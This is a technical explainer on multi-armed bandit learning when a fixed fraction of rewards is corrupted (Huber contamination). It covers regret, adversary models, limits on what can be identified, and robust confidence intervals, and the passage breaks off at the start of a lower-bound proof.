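# Huber contamination in bandit learning: what a learner can identify when some rewards are corrupt

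## The contamination model and the learner's task

A *multi-armed bandit* is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round a learner, usually an algorithm, picks one of several options and observes only that option's numerical reward. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Huber contamination* comes from robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are wrong. It assumes that each observation has a small, fixed probability of coming from a source unrelated to the quantity under study. A bandit learner under Huber contamination must find or exploit the best option even though some of the rewards are corrupt and not marked as such.

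William Thompson introduced the bandit problem in 1933 to design clinical trials that adapt as results come in, and Herbert Robbins popularised it in 1952. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose headlines and advertisements. Corrupt rewards can arise in all these settings. A laboratory may misrecord a patient's response to a drug. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) gives two other examples, careless answers to online surveys and malware that clicks on a company's advertisements to make them look popular.

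### Arms, gaps and regret

Each option is an *arm*, and choosing it once is a *pull*. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) presents the basic model, in which every arm has a fixed reward distribution unknown to the learner, and every pull gives an independent draw from it. The quality of an arm is its mean reward. If a news site tests headlines, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, a headline's mean reward is the probability of a click. The *gap* of an arm, written Δ, is the best arm's mean minus that arm's mean.

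The learner could have either of two goals. The first is to earn as much reward as possible while learning. Performance is then usually measured by *regret*, the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time. If μ* is the best mean and the learner makes T pulls, regret is μ*T minus the sum of the means of the arms it pulled. Equivalently, regret is the sum of each arm's gap times the number of times the learner pulled that arm. A learner with this goal has to balance *exploration*, trying arms to learn about them, against *exploitation*, pulling the arm that looks best so far.

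The other goal is *best-arm identification*, in which the learner pulls arms until it is ready to stop, then names one as the best. It must be right with a stated probability, say 95%, using as few pulls as it can. Pulling a bad arm is no worse than pulling a good one, because only the final answer and the number of pulls count. A company that tests several designs before launching one has roughly this problem.

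Standard algorithms for both goals rely on averages. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins puts an interval of radius √(2 log T / n) around the average of n pulls, and the arm's mean lies inside it with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. The interval shrinks as n grows, and once the intervals of two arms no longer overlap, the learner can drop the worse arm. With T = 100,000, separating two arms whose means differ by 0.1 takes roughly 9,200 pulls of each, and a difference of 0.2 takes about a quarter as many. Enough pulls will reveal any gap, however small, because each arm's average converges to its true mean, but contamination removes this guarantee.

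### A hidden coin flip

Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, describe a contaminated round step by step:

1. The learner pulls an arm.
2. A biased coin comes up heads with probability ε, the *contamination rate*.
3. On tails, the learner sees a draw from the arm's *clean distribution* F. On heads, it sees a draw from a *contaminating distribution* G.

Y denotes the clean draw, Z the corrupt one, and D the coin, with D = 1 for heads. The learner observes X = (1 − D)Y + DZ. If the coin is independent of the clean draw, the observations follow the mixture (1 − ε)F + εG, so the probability that X falls below any given value is 1 − ε times the probability under F, plus ε times the probability under G.

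The model puts almost no restriction on G, which can differ between arms, need not have a finite mean, and in most versions can change from round to round. F stays the same throughout. The rate ε must be below one half because, at one half, swapping F and G would leave the mixture unchanged, and the learner could not identify the clean distribution from any amount of data. Many algorithms also require ε, or an upper bound on it, as input.

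The learner never sees the coin, and a strange reward is not proof of corruption. Basu and colleagues give the example of a beekeeper who compares treatments against varroa mites by hand-counting the dead mites that fall from the hive. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution (the textbook model for counts of independent events) with a mean of 100, their standard deviation would be 10. A published data set with about that mean had a standard deviation above 200. Miscounting could explain the excess, but so could real variation between hives or weeks, and the two are hard to separate. A corrupt reward can also look ordinary, since draws from G can fall among the plausible values.

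Because a coin flip decides whether each reward is corrupt, the number of corrupt rewards is random. In 1,000 pulls at ε = 0.01, it averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses the same model for learners whose actions also change their surroundings, and modifies a standard robust average to allow for this randomness. Niss and Tewari instead require that, at every moment, at most a fraction ε of the rewards seen so far from each arm be corrupt. With ε = 0.01, the first 99 rewards from each arm must then be clean, whereas under the coin-flip model even the first can be corrupt.

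The mixture formula goes back to Peter Huber's 1964 paper *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, which studied how to estimate the centre of a normal distribution when gross errors affect a fraction ε of the observations. Huber credited John Tukey with asking a few years earlier what happens if the data deviate slightly from the assumed normal distribution. The answer was that the sample mean can perform "catastrophically" badly, even when the deviation seems mild. *A Conversation with Peter Huber* (Buja and Künsch, 2008) records that Huber wrote the paper as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, shortly after moving from pure mathematics into statistics. It also discusses a comparison between robust methods and insurance, which Huber attributes to Frank Anscombe, in which the user accepts a small loss up front in exchange for protection against things going really wrong.

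Huber noticed that his model does not uniquely determine the centre of the clean distribution. He considered this ambiguity small when ε is small, and of little practical importance. That is often reasonable for a single estimate, but a bandit learner has to compare arms, and the difference between two arms can be smaller than the uncertainty about either of them.

### Three arms in the wrong order

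A little contamination can mislead an average. In a simulation from *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), three arms have clean means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, so arm 3 is the best. The contamination rate is 1%, and corrupt draws centre on 10 for the first two arms and on −20 for the third.

| Arm | Clean mean | Centre of corrupt draws | Calculation | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 10 | 0.892 |
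| 2 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 10 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −20 | 0.99 × 1.0 + 0.01 × (−20) | 0.790 |

The best arm now looks like the worst, and arm 2 looks like the best. As data accumulate, the average for arm 3 settles closer to 0.79, so a learner that relies on averages becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

The order changes because the contamination differs between arms. If the corrupt draws centred on 10 for all three arms, the observed means would be 0.892, 0.991 and 1.090, and the best arm would still have the highest mean. A common contaminating distribution shifts every arm's mean towards the same value and shrinks the gaps by a factor of 1 − ε, but it preserves the ranking. The ranking can change only when G varies between arms, which the model allows.

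### Scoring the learner on clean reward

Most work on this model measures the learner's performance by *clean regret*. The learner sees corrupt rewards, but its score depends only on the clean means of the arms it pulls. In the example, a learner that always pulls arm 2 loses 0.1 per round, so its clean regret over 10,000 rounds is 1,000. The learner cannot compute this number because it does not know the clean means.

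An alternative is to compare the clean reward of the best arm with the rewards the learner observed. Niss and Tewari argue that this measure is not very informative about performance, and the three arms support their argument. Over 10,000 rounds, arm 3, the best arm, yields 10,000 in clean reward on average. A learner that always pulls it observes about 7,900 and appears to have lost 2,100, while a learner that always pulls arm 2 observes about 9,910 and appears to have lost only 90. The measure therefore ranks the worse learner higher. It can also be negative. If the corrupt draws of arm 2 centred on 20 instead of 10, that arm's observed mean would be 1.091, and a learner that kept pulling it would seem to beat the best possible result. Basu and colleagues also point out that when G has no finite mean, neither does the contaminated distribution, so regret on observed rewards may be undefined.

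Clean regret fits best when corruption changes the recorded reward but not the actual outcome. A clerical error in a drug trial does not change the patient's health, and a fake click does not bring the advertiser a customer. Clean regret fits less well for some other cases that Basu and colleagues have in mind, such as hail or a sudden outbreak of pests. Hail destroys the crop, so clean regret measures how good a treatment is in ordinary seasons but leaves out a loss that the farmer still bears.

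The same principle applies to best-arm identification. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) brought Huber's model to that task in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*. They judge the learner's answer by the clean distribution of the arm it names, and they compare arms by their medians (the value with half of the draws below it) instead of their means. The learner has to name an arm whose clean median is close to the best one, within a margin that includes the error that no amount of data can remove.

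### Bounded and unbounded rewards

How much corruption can shift an arm's average reward depends on how far the corrupt rewards can lie from the clean mean. Let μ be the arm's clean mean and ν the mean of its contaminating distribution. The observed mean is (1 − ε)μ + εν, which differs from μ by ε(ν − μ).

Suppose first that all rewards, clean and corrupt, lie between 0 and 1. Then ν − μ cannot exceed 1 in size, so the observed mean is off by at most ε. An adversary trying to reverse the order of two arms would do best to set the better arm's corrupt rewards to 0 and the other arm's to 1. The observed means would then be (1 − ε)μ₁ and (1 − ε)μ₂ + ε, and the better arm would still have the higher observed mean as long as μ₁ − μ₂ is larger than ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.01 that threshold is about 0.0101, so the adversary could not reverse the order of two arms separated by 0.1, the gap between neighbouring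 arms in the table.

If corrupt rewards are unbounded, the adversary can shift an arm's observed mean by any amount at any positive contamination rate ε. To lower the mean by d, the adversary centres the corrupt draws at μ − d/ε. In the example, lowering arm 3's observed mean by 0.21 at ε = 0.01 requires a centre of −20. At half that rate, a centre of −41 has the same effect.

A bound also has to be reasonably tight to be useful. Altschuler and colleagues imagine a survey of academic salaries, which might range from zero to a million dollars. If a tenth of the answers are corrupt, the average can be off by roughly $100,000, which may well be more than the differences the survey was meant to find. The median moves much less, because most salaries are fairly close to it and replacing a tenth of the answers shifts it only past some of the neighbouring values. This is one reason so many algorithms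 for contaminated bandits use medians, or averages that leave out the most extreme observations. A learner that knows the range of the clean rewards can also replace any reading outside that range with the nearest value in it, so that the corrupt rewards are bounded too.

### What the adversary may see and choose

So far the coin has been independent of everything else, and G could be any distribution. Researchers often call the source of the corrupt rewards an *adversary*, even when no one intends harm, because a guarantee against the worst case also covers honest mistakes. Altschuler and colleagues define three adversaries of increasing power, which differ in whether they may see the clean rewards and whether they may choose when to corrupt.

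The *oblivious* adversary fixes all the contaminating distributions in advance, and the coin alone determines which rewards it replaces. Examples include recording errors in a clinical trial and bugs that distort users' responses to a new software feature.

The *prescient* adversary knows every clean reward and every coin flip, including future ones, and can use that knowledge to choose each corrupt value. It cannot choose when to corrupt a reward, because the coin flips determine that. This could happen if all the data already exist and someone gains access to them before they reach the learner.

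The *malicious* adversary may do both. It can make the coin depend on the clean reward, and so choose which rewards to replace, as long as the overall probability of corruption stays at ε. Altschuler and colleagues give the example of hackers who put more effort into changing some samples than others, depending on the samples' values.

By choosing which rewards to corrupt, a malicious adversary can bias the clean rewards that remain, whatever values it puts in place of the others. Suppose an arm's clean rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.1. A prescient adversary replaces a random tenth of the rewards, so the surviving rewards still have a mean of 0.5. A malicious adversary can corrupt a reward exactly when it is above 0.9. This also happens a tenth of the time, but it leaves no clean rewards above 0.9 and lowers their mean to 0.45. The surviving rewards no longer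 follow F, so the mixture (1 − ε)F + εG no longer describes what the learner sees.

Even the malicious adversary cannot concentrate all its corruption in the first few pulls of an arm, because the pairs of clean reward and coin flip are independent from one pull to the next.

### Corruption budgets

A separate line of research drops that restriction and instead limits the total corruption. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. In each round the adversary sees the clean rewards of all the arms and may change them, knowing the learner's past choices but not which arm it is about to pull. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and the sum over all rounds may not exceed a *corruption budget* C. The adversary may use the budget in any rounds it likes. Corruption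 in early rounds is especially effective, because many standard algorithms rule out arms based on a short initial phase. Lykouris and colleagues measure regret on the corrupted rewards, whereas Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use the clean means. The choice matters less here than under Huber contamination, because changes that add up to at most C can change the difference between two arms' total rewards by at most 2C.

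Under a fixed contamination rate ε, the total corruption eventually exceeds any fixed budget C. Over T rounds the learner sees about εT corrupt rewards, and if each differs from the clean reward by c on average, the total corruption is about εcT. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the total is around 50 after 10,000 rounds and around 5,000 after a million. Counting changes to arms that the learner did not pull could only increase it. Under a fixed budget, the average corruption per round is at most C/T, which falls towards zero as T grows, so the learner can eventually overcome the corruption. The regret guarantees for the fixed-budget model, which *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) summarises, contain a term proportional to C. If C grows in proportion to T, so does that term, and the guarantees then allow a constant loss in every round. If the corrupt rewards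 are unbounded, a single one can exceed any budget set in advance.

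## Proofs that infinite data do not reveal an arm's true mean

More data normally make an estimate more precise. Under Huber contamination they do so only up to a point, because arms with different clean distributions can produce the same observations. Take one arm with clean distribution F and contaminating distribution G, and another with F′ and G′. If

(1 − ε)F + εG = (1 − ε)F′ + εG′,

then the rewards from both arms follow exactly the same distribution. Whatever calculation the learner runs on its data, each possible answer is as likely for one arm as for the other, after ten pulls or ten billion. If F and F′ have different means, no method can get both right.

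The *identified set* of an arm contains every clean mean (or median) that is consistent with the exact distribution of its observed rewards. Even with infinite data, a learner could not tell which of these values is the true one. Guessing the middle of the set gives an error of at most half its length, and no other guess has a smaller worst-case error, because the truth could lie at either end. The *unavoidable bias*, U, is the largest such error that contamination can force on the learner.

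### Sliding a uniform distribution

In a simple example from Altschuler and colleagues, an arm's clean rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, and ε is 0.1. The adversary draws corrupt rewards uniformly from two strips just outside this range, each of width c = ε/(1 − ε), or about 0.111. Clean rewards have a total probability of 0.9 over a width of 2, so their density is 0.45. Corrupt rewards have a total probability of 0.1 over a combined width of 0.222, so their density is also 0.45. The observed rewards are therefore uniform between −1.111 and 1.111, with no visible boundary between clean and corrupt rewards.

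An arm with clean rewards uniform between −0.9 and 1.1 can produce the same observations if its corrupt rewards fill the rest of the range. So can any other shift of the clean distribution by up to c in either direction. The identified set for the mean runs from −0.111 to 0.111, even for a learner that knows the clean rewards are uniform over a range of width 2. If two arms have clean means at opposite ends of this set, their gap is 0.222, but the learner cannot tell them apart. The oblivious adversary, the weakest of the three, is enough to cause this.

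### Clicks, sales and other 0/1 rewards

When a reward records whether something happened, such as a click or a sale, the clean distribution comes down to one number, the clean success rate p. The corrupt rewards must also be 0 or 1, since the learner would spot anything else. If g is the share of ones among them, the observed success rate is q = (1 − ε)p + εg, so p = (q − εg)/(1 − ε). The learner can estimate q as precisely as it likes, but its data say nothing about g, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting g to 1 gives the lowest possible clean rate, and setting it to 0 gives the highest:

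(q − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ p ≤ q/(1 − ε).

Any part of this interval below 0 or above 1 drops out. At ε = 0.1, three observed rates give these intervals:

| Observed success rate | Lowest clean rate | Highest clean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.556 | 0.667 |
| 0.55 | 0.500 | 0.611 |
| 0.48 | 0.422 | 0.533 |

The intervals for the observed rates 0.60 and 0.55 overlap, so either arm could be the better one. If half of each arm's corrupt rewards are ones, the clean rates are 0.611 and 0.556, and the first arm is better. But if ones make up 96% of the first arm's corrupt rewards and 1% of the second's, the same observed rates come from clean rates of 0.56 and 0.61, and the second arm is better.

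The intervals for observed rates of 0.60 and 0.48 do not overlap. The first arm has a clean rate of at least 0.556 and the second of at most 0.533, so the learner can be sure the first is better. In general, two arms' intervals do not overlap when their observed rates differ by more than ε.

A learner that already knows the gap between the true means is larger than ε/(1 − ε), here 0.111, can trust the order of the observed means, 0.60 and 0.55, because contamination cannot reverse a gap of that size. Without that knowledge, it cannot rule out a smaller gap in the opposite direction.

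Low success rates are especially difficult. Suppose ε = 0.1 and users appear to click on one advertisement 5% of the time and on another 3% of the time. The clean rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.6% for the first and from 0 to 3.3% for the second. Both ranges start at 0 because every click on both advertisements could be fake.

All these intervals assume that the coin is independent of the clean reward. A malicious adversary can instead corrupt only failures, or only successes, so that every corruption changes the outcome. The clean rate can then be anywhere from q − ε to q + ε. An observed rate of 0.60 is consistent with clean rates from 0.50 to 0.70, and 0.48 is consistent with 0.38 to 0.58. These intervals overlap, so the learner can no longer tell which arm is better.

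### Bounds for any kind of reward

Economists worked out the general form of these intervals long before anyone applied them to bandits. In *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, Manski and Horowitz (1995) questioned the usual aim of robust statistics, which is to find a single estimate that errors do not change much. They argued that the reason for giving a single estimate is unclear when the data do not determine the quantity of interest, and they proposed estimating bounds on that quantity instead.

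The working-paper version, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), bounds the clean mean by trimming the observed distribution. The clean mean is lowest if the corrupt rewards are the largest ones, so the lower bound is the average after removing the top fraction ε. The upper bound is the average after removing the bottom fraction ε. For 0/1 rewards with q = 0.60 and ε = 0.1, the top tenth contains only ones, so the lower bound is 0.50/0.90 ≈ 0.556, as before. The bounds on the clean median are two percentiles of the observed rewards, the 45th and the 55th when ε = 0.1.

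Horowitz and Manski applied their method to the incomes of US households in 1989. In a government survey of 60,000 households, up to 12.1% had not given full answers, and the Census Bureau had estimated the missing answers. In the published data, 51.5% of households had an income below $30,000. If failing to answer had nothing to do with income, the true share was between 44.8% and 58.6%, and the median income was between about $25,500 and $33,000. Without that assumption, the ranges widen to 39.4–63.6% and $22,000–$37,300. Sampling error is small in a survey of this size, so a larger survey with the same response rate would have narrowed these ranges very little.

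The bounds require an upper limit on ε but not its exact value. The identified set for a given contamination rate contains the sets for all lower rates, so a learner that knows only that ε is at most 0.1 can use the set for ε = 0.1.

### Gaussian rewards and the median

A learner that knows the shape of the clean distribution can rule out more possibilities. Much of the theory assumes that rewards are Gaussian (normally distributed) with an unknown mean μ and a known standard deviation σ. Below, Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is less than x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

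The first step is to find how far contamination can move the median. To push it up as far as possible, the adversary places every corrupt reward above all the clean ones. Half of all observations lie below the observed median m, and these are all clean, so (1 − ε)Φ((m − μ)/σ) = 1/2. Solving for the distance between the observed median and the clean mean gives

b = σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

At ε = 0.1, b is about 0.14σ. The same limit applies in the other direction, so the observed median is always within b of the clean mean.

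The second step is to show that no other method can guarantee a smaller error. Take two arms whose clean means are exactly 2b apart. Agrawal and colleagues construct a mixture that both arms can produce:

1. Draw the bell curves of the two clean distributions, and scale each by 1 − ε.
2. At every point, keep the higher of the two curves. Left of the midpoint between the means, this is the curve of the arm with the lower mean. Right of it, it is the other arm's curve.
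3. Check the total area. The part left of the midpoint has area (1 − ε)Φ(b/σ), which is 1/2 by the definition of b. So does the part on the right. The outline therefore has area 1 and is a valid probability distribution.
4. Subtract either arm's scaled curve from the outline. The remainder is never negative and has area ε, so it is a valid set of corrupt rewards for that arm.

The two arms have identical observed distributions, so an estimator must return the same value for both. Their clean means are 2b apart, so that value is off by at least b for one of them. The median of the mixture is the midpoint of the two means, so its error is b for each arm, and no other contamination makes its error larger. The median therefore has the smallest possible worst-case bias, and for Gaussian rewards U equals b.

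Removing outliers would not help here, because few of the corrupt rewards are outliers. When ε = 0.1, fewer than 2% of the lower-mean arm's corrupt rewards are more than three standard deviations above its mean.

The argument also works for other clean distributions that are symmetric with a single peak, if the distribution's own quantile replaces the Gaussian one. Agrawal and colleagues take this result from a textbook by Huber and Elvezio Ronchetti. The result does not extend to skewed rewards, such as incomes or waiting times, whose median and mean differ, because the median is then a wrong estimate of the mean even without contamination.

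### How large a gap can stay hidden

If the clean means of two Gaussian arms are more than 2b apart, their observed medians are always in the right order. If they are 2b apart or less, the adversary can make the arms look identical. The smallest distinguishable gap is therefore twice the unavoidable bias. The table gives this gap for Gaussian rewards, for rewards between 0 and 1, and for rewards known only to have a standard deviation of at most σ.

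| ε | Rewards between 0 and 1: ε/(1 − ε) | Gaussian: 2σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) | Standard deviation at most σ: 2σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.025σ | 0.20σ |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.13σ | 0.47σ |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.28σ | 0.71σ |
| 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.64σ | 1.15σ |
| 0.30 | 0.429 | 1.13σ | 1.73σ |
| 0.40 | 0.667 | 1.93σ | 2.83σ |
| 0.45 | 0.818 | 2.67σ | 4.24σ |

The simulation used clean means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.5 and ε = 0.01. The smallest distinguishable gap was about 0.013, far below the 0.1 gaps between adjacent arms. The averages put the arms in the wrong order, but the data contained enough information to find the best one. At a contamination rate of about 7.4%, the smallest distinguishable gap reaches 0.1, and the adversary could make the two best arms look the same.

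The formula for a limited standard deviation follows from another small example. At ε = 0.1, suppose an arm's observed rewards are −M a tenth of the time, M a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. If every reward of M is corrupt, the clean rewards are −M with probability 1/9 and 0 otherwise, so their mean is −M/9. If every reward of −M is corrupt, the clean mean is M/9. If the clean rewards have a standard deviation of at most σ, M can be at most about 3.18σ, so the two possible means can be up to about 0.71σ apart.

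When ε is small, the hidden gap is roughly ε for rewards between 0 and 1 and 2.5εσ for Gaussian rewards, but it is proportional to √ε when the learner knows only an upper bound on the standard deviation. Reducing contamination from 10% to 0.1% therefore shrinks the Gaussian gap by a factor of about 110, but shrinks the gap in the last case by a factor of only 11. In *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, Wang and Ramdas (2023) also prove a √ε limit, under a slightly broader type of contamination. For some distributions with standard deviation at most σ, any valid confidence interval for the mean is very likely to be at least σ√ε wide, however many observations it uses.

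With no limit on the tails of the clean distribution, the adversary can make M arbitrarily large. The two possible means can then be any distance apart, so the error in estimating a mean has no finite bound. Particular data may still narrow the range of possible means. If M turns out to be 9, Horowitz and Manski's method puts the clean mean between −1 and 1. But their method assumes that the exact observed distribution is known, and a learner with a finite sample could have missed a very rare, very large reward. For this reason, as Wang and Ramdas note, no useful confidence interval for the mean exists without some known limit on the tails, even when all the data are clean.

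The median does not have this problem. Altschuler and colleagues show that, for any clean distribution, the observed median stays between two percentiles of the clean rewards, roughly the 44th and 56th at ε = 0.1. The standard Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that its mean does not exist, yet its median moves by at most 0.18 at this contamination rate.

All three gaps grow quickly as ε approaches one half, and the Gaussian gap reaches 4.1σ at ε = 0.49. At ε = one half, swapping F and G leaves the mixture unchanged. Since F and G can be any two distributions, the adversary can hide a gap of any size.

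### When the order survives

A learner can rank two arms without knowing their exact means, for example when the gap between those means is larger than the arms' unavoidable biases combined. The number of pulls the learner needs then depends on the *effective gap*, which is the gap minus the combined biases.

If all the arms share the same contaminating distribution, the observed means stay in the right order and the gaps between them are only multiplied by 1 − ε. For example, if the observed success rates are 0.60 and 0.55 and ε is exactly 0.1, the clean gap must be 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. The clean rates could be as low as 0.556 and 0.500 or as high as 0.667 and 0.611, but the gap between them is the same in every case.

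Medians are less reliable in this case. Altschuler and colleagues remark that a shared contaminating distribution keeps the arms' medians in the same order. This is true if the clean distributions are shifted copies of each other, or if one arm is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given threshold, but it can fail if their shapes differ. Suppose arm A's clean rewards are uniform between 4 and 6, with median 5, and arm B's are uniform between 0 and 9.8, with median 4.9. If every corrupt reward is 100 and ε is 0.1, the observed medians are 5.11 for A and 5.44 for B. Arm B's median moves further because its rewards are more spread out, so the worse arm now has the higher median. The observed means, 14.50 and 14.41, are still in the right order.

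The learner can also identify the gap if corruption adds noise with the same distribution to every arm's rewards, as when one faulty sensor adds errors to all the readings. The observed distributions are then copies of each other, shifted by the gap.

The learner has to know from a source other than the rewards that one of these conditions holds. Observed rates of 0.60 and 0.55 are equally consistent with shared contamination and with contamination that differs between the arms.

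### When the contamination rate is unknown

A learner can compute a median without knowing ε, but it needs ε to judge how far off the median might be. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*. For Gaussian data, an estimator can reach essentially the best possible accuracy without knowing ε, but giving a valid margin of error is much harder. Many bandit algorithms use margins of error to decide which arms to drop and which to explore further.

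With 0/1 rewards, the data contain no information about ε, because a mixture of clean and corrupt coin flips looks like any other series of coin flips. The learner therefore has to assume a cap on the contamination rate and use the interval for that cap. With a cap of 0.1, an observed success rate of 0.60 gives an interval from 0.556 to 0.667, even if every reward was clean. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) extends the analysis to rewards that count successes over several trials and also finds that the difficulty depends critically on whether ε is known.

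Wang and Ramdas construct *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that remain valid at every moment, so the learner can stop at any time. Their method requires ε and an upper bound on the variance as inputs. They left open whether constructing a robust interval requires knowing ε.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least an upper bound on ε that is below one half. Their proof turns a confidence limit into a test. Suppose the learner has an upper limit on an arm's clean mean that is valid at every moment with probability 1 − δ. It can pull the arm until this limit falls below some threshold, then declare that the mean is below it too. The expected number of pulls is at least log(1/δ) divided by a KL divergence, which measures how quickly samples from one distribution can be told from samples of another. Here, the two are the most similar pair of observed distributions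 such that this arm can produce the first and an arm with a mean at or above the threshold can produce the second.

If ε can take any value below one half, the adversary can make these two distributions as similar as it likes, because at one half it could swap clean and corrupt rewards. Their KL divergence then falls to zero, and the required number of pulls grows without limit. For Gaussian rewards, this happens at a smaller ε, as soon as the smallest distinguishable gap reaches the distance between the arm's mean and the threshold.

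The proof concerns the worst contamination. It rules out an interval that is always valid and certain to become narrow, whatever the contamination, but some intervals can still be useful. If an arm's observed success rate is 0.1, for example, its clean rate is at most 0.2 for any ε below one half.

**Intervals that adapt.** *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) shows how well a confidence interval can adapt to an unknown ε when rewards are Gaussian with known variance. In the main result, the learner knows only that ε is at most 0.05. The interval is shorter when the actual contamination is lower, and the learner does not have to estimate ε.

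It works because contamination can add observations to the tails but cannot remove the clean ones. Suppose an arm's rewards happen to be clean, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the learner wants to know whether the clean mean could be 1. About 32 in a million of its observations are above 4. If the clean mean were 1, about 1,350 in a million clean rewards would be above 4. Even if almost half the data were corrupt, the learner would see at least 675 in a million, so it can rule out a mean of 1. Ruling out smaller shifts requires looking further into the tail, where observations are very rare.

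Confidence intervals shrink much more slowly with more data when ε is unknown. The best interval from n observations has a length of order 1/√n + ε when ε is known, and 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) when it is not. On clean data, increasing n from 10,000 to a million reduces the guaranteed length of Luo and Gao's 95% interval for unknown ε only from about 1.8σ to 1.3σ. The usual interval for data known to be clean shrinks from 0.039σ to 0.0039σ.

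A simpler method is to treat the cap as the true contamination rate and build an interval around the median. With a cap of 0.05 and a million observations, the interval is about 0.14σ long. Luo and Gao's formula, with its present constants, would give a shorter interval only at sample sizes far beyond any real experiment. If the cap is very low, of order 1/√n, not knowing ε lengthens the interval by at most a constant factor.

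The result depends heavily on the Gaussian's thin tails. For the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, Luo and Gao prove that no valid interval can shrink to zero when ε is unknown, even with unlimited clean data. With a cap of 0.05 on ε, clean Laplace rewards centred on 0 with scale 1 can have exactly the same distribution as rewards centred on 0.05 with 5% contamination. For uniform rewards of known width, the best interval length is of order 1/n + ε, much shorter than in the Gaussian case.

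The type of contamination matters too. Wang and Ramdas allow any observed distribution within a *total variation distance* of ε from the clean one, so the probability of any event changes by at most ε. The adversary can then remove clean rewards from the tail as well as add corrupt ones. Luo and Gao show that under this broader model an interval cannot adapt to an unknown ε, even for Gaussian rewards, and that using the cap is the best the learner can do, up to a constant factor.

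The results are therefore compatible, because they rest on different assumptions:

| Work | Clean rewards | Contamination | Information about ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ramdas | Known limit on the variance | Total variation distance of at most ε | ε is known | Intervals valid at every moment, with a width that cannot fall below order σ√ε |
| Agrawal and colleagues | A given family of distributions | Huber mixture | No bound below 1/2 | No valid interval that narrows under every contamination |
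| Luo and Gao | Gaussian, known variance | Huber mixture | Cap of 0.05, extended to 0.49 | For a fixed n, length of order 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Gaussian vectors with d components, known covariance | Huber mixture | Cap of 0.05 | As for Luo and Gao, with n/d in place of n |

Luo and Gao also give a version of their interval that remains valid for contamination rates up to 0.99. This is consistent with the impossibility proof because the interval has no guaranteed length at such high rates. Diakonikolas and colleagues add that computing the best possible confidence set is infeasible for vectors with many components. Extra structure can make the problem easier. For example, *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) describes a regression model in which an interval can adapt to an unknown ε.

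**Choosing the cap.** Even a slightly wrong cap on ε can cause problems for a learner that relies on it. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies the task of deciding which of two known distributions generated a contaminated sample. It constructs cases in which a small relative increase in ε greatly increases the number of observations needed, so a learner whose cap is slightly too high may need far more data. Setting the cap slightly too low can be worse, because in some cases the two error probabilities of the standard robust test then add up to nearly 1, which is about as bad as guessing.

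Gaussian arms have a similar sharp boundary. With enough pulls, a learner can detect a gap of 0.28σ when ε is 0.100, but at 0.101 the adversary can hide it completely.

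## Proofs of what contamination costs when the best arm can still be found

A learner can find the better of two arms if their gap is larger than the smallest distinguishable gap. Contamination still makes this harder, because corrupt rewards can make the two arms' observations more alike, so that each pull gives less information. Researchers measure this effect by proving *lower bounds*, which show that every algorithm needs at least a certain number of pulls or suffers at least a certain regret. A guarantee for a particular algorithm limits its pulls or regret from above. If that limit matches the lower bound, no other algorithm can improve on it.

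Most of these proofs are based on counting the evidence a learner needs to tell which of two distributions produced its data. The KL divergence measures the evidence in a typical observation. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, over draws from the true distribution. To keep its error probability below a small δ, the learner needs total evidence of about log(1/δ), using natural logarithms, which takes roughly log(1/δ) divided by the KL divergence in observations. For Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of Δ, the divergence is Δ²/2, so halving the gap quadruples the number of pulls needed.

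### Best-arm identification and the effective gap

Under contamination, the effective gap takes the place of the gap in this rule. Altschuler and colleagues prove this for arms compared by their medians. For any effective gaps below 1/3, any ε below 1/15 and any error probability δ below 0.15, they construct a contaminated bandit that is hard for every algorithm. To name the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ, an algorithm needs on average at least

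constant × log(1/δ) × (sum of 1/Δ̃² over the worse arms)

pulls, where Δ̃ is an arm's effective gap. If the learner may settle for an arm with an effective gap of at most α, then α replaces any smaller effective gap in the formula.

The proof converts an ordinary bandit problem, for which earlier work had already established a lower bound, into a contaminated one. With ε = 0.05, it works like this:

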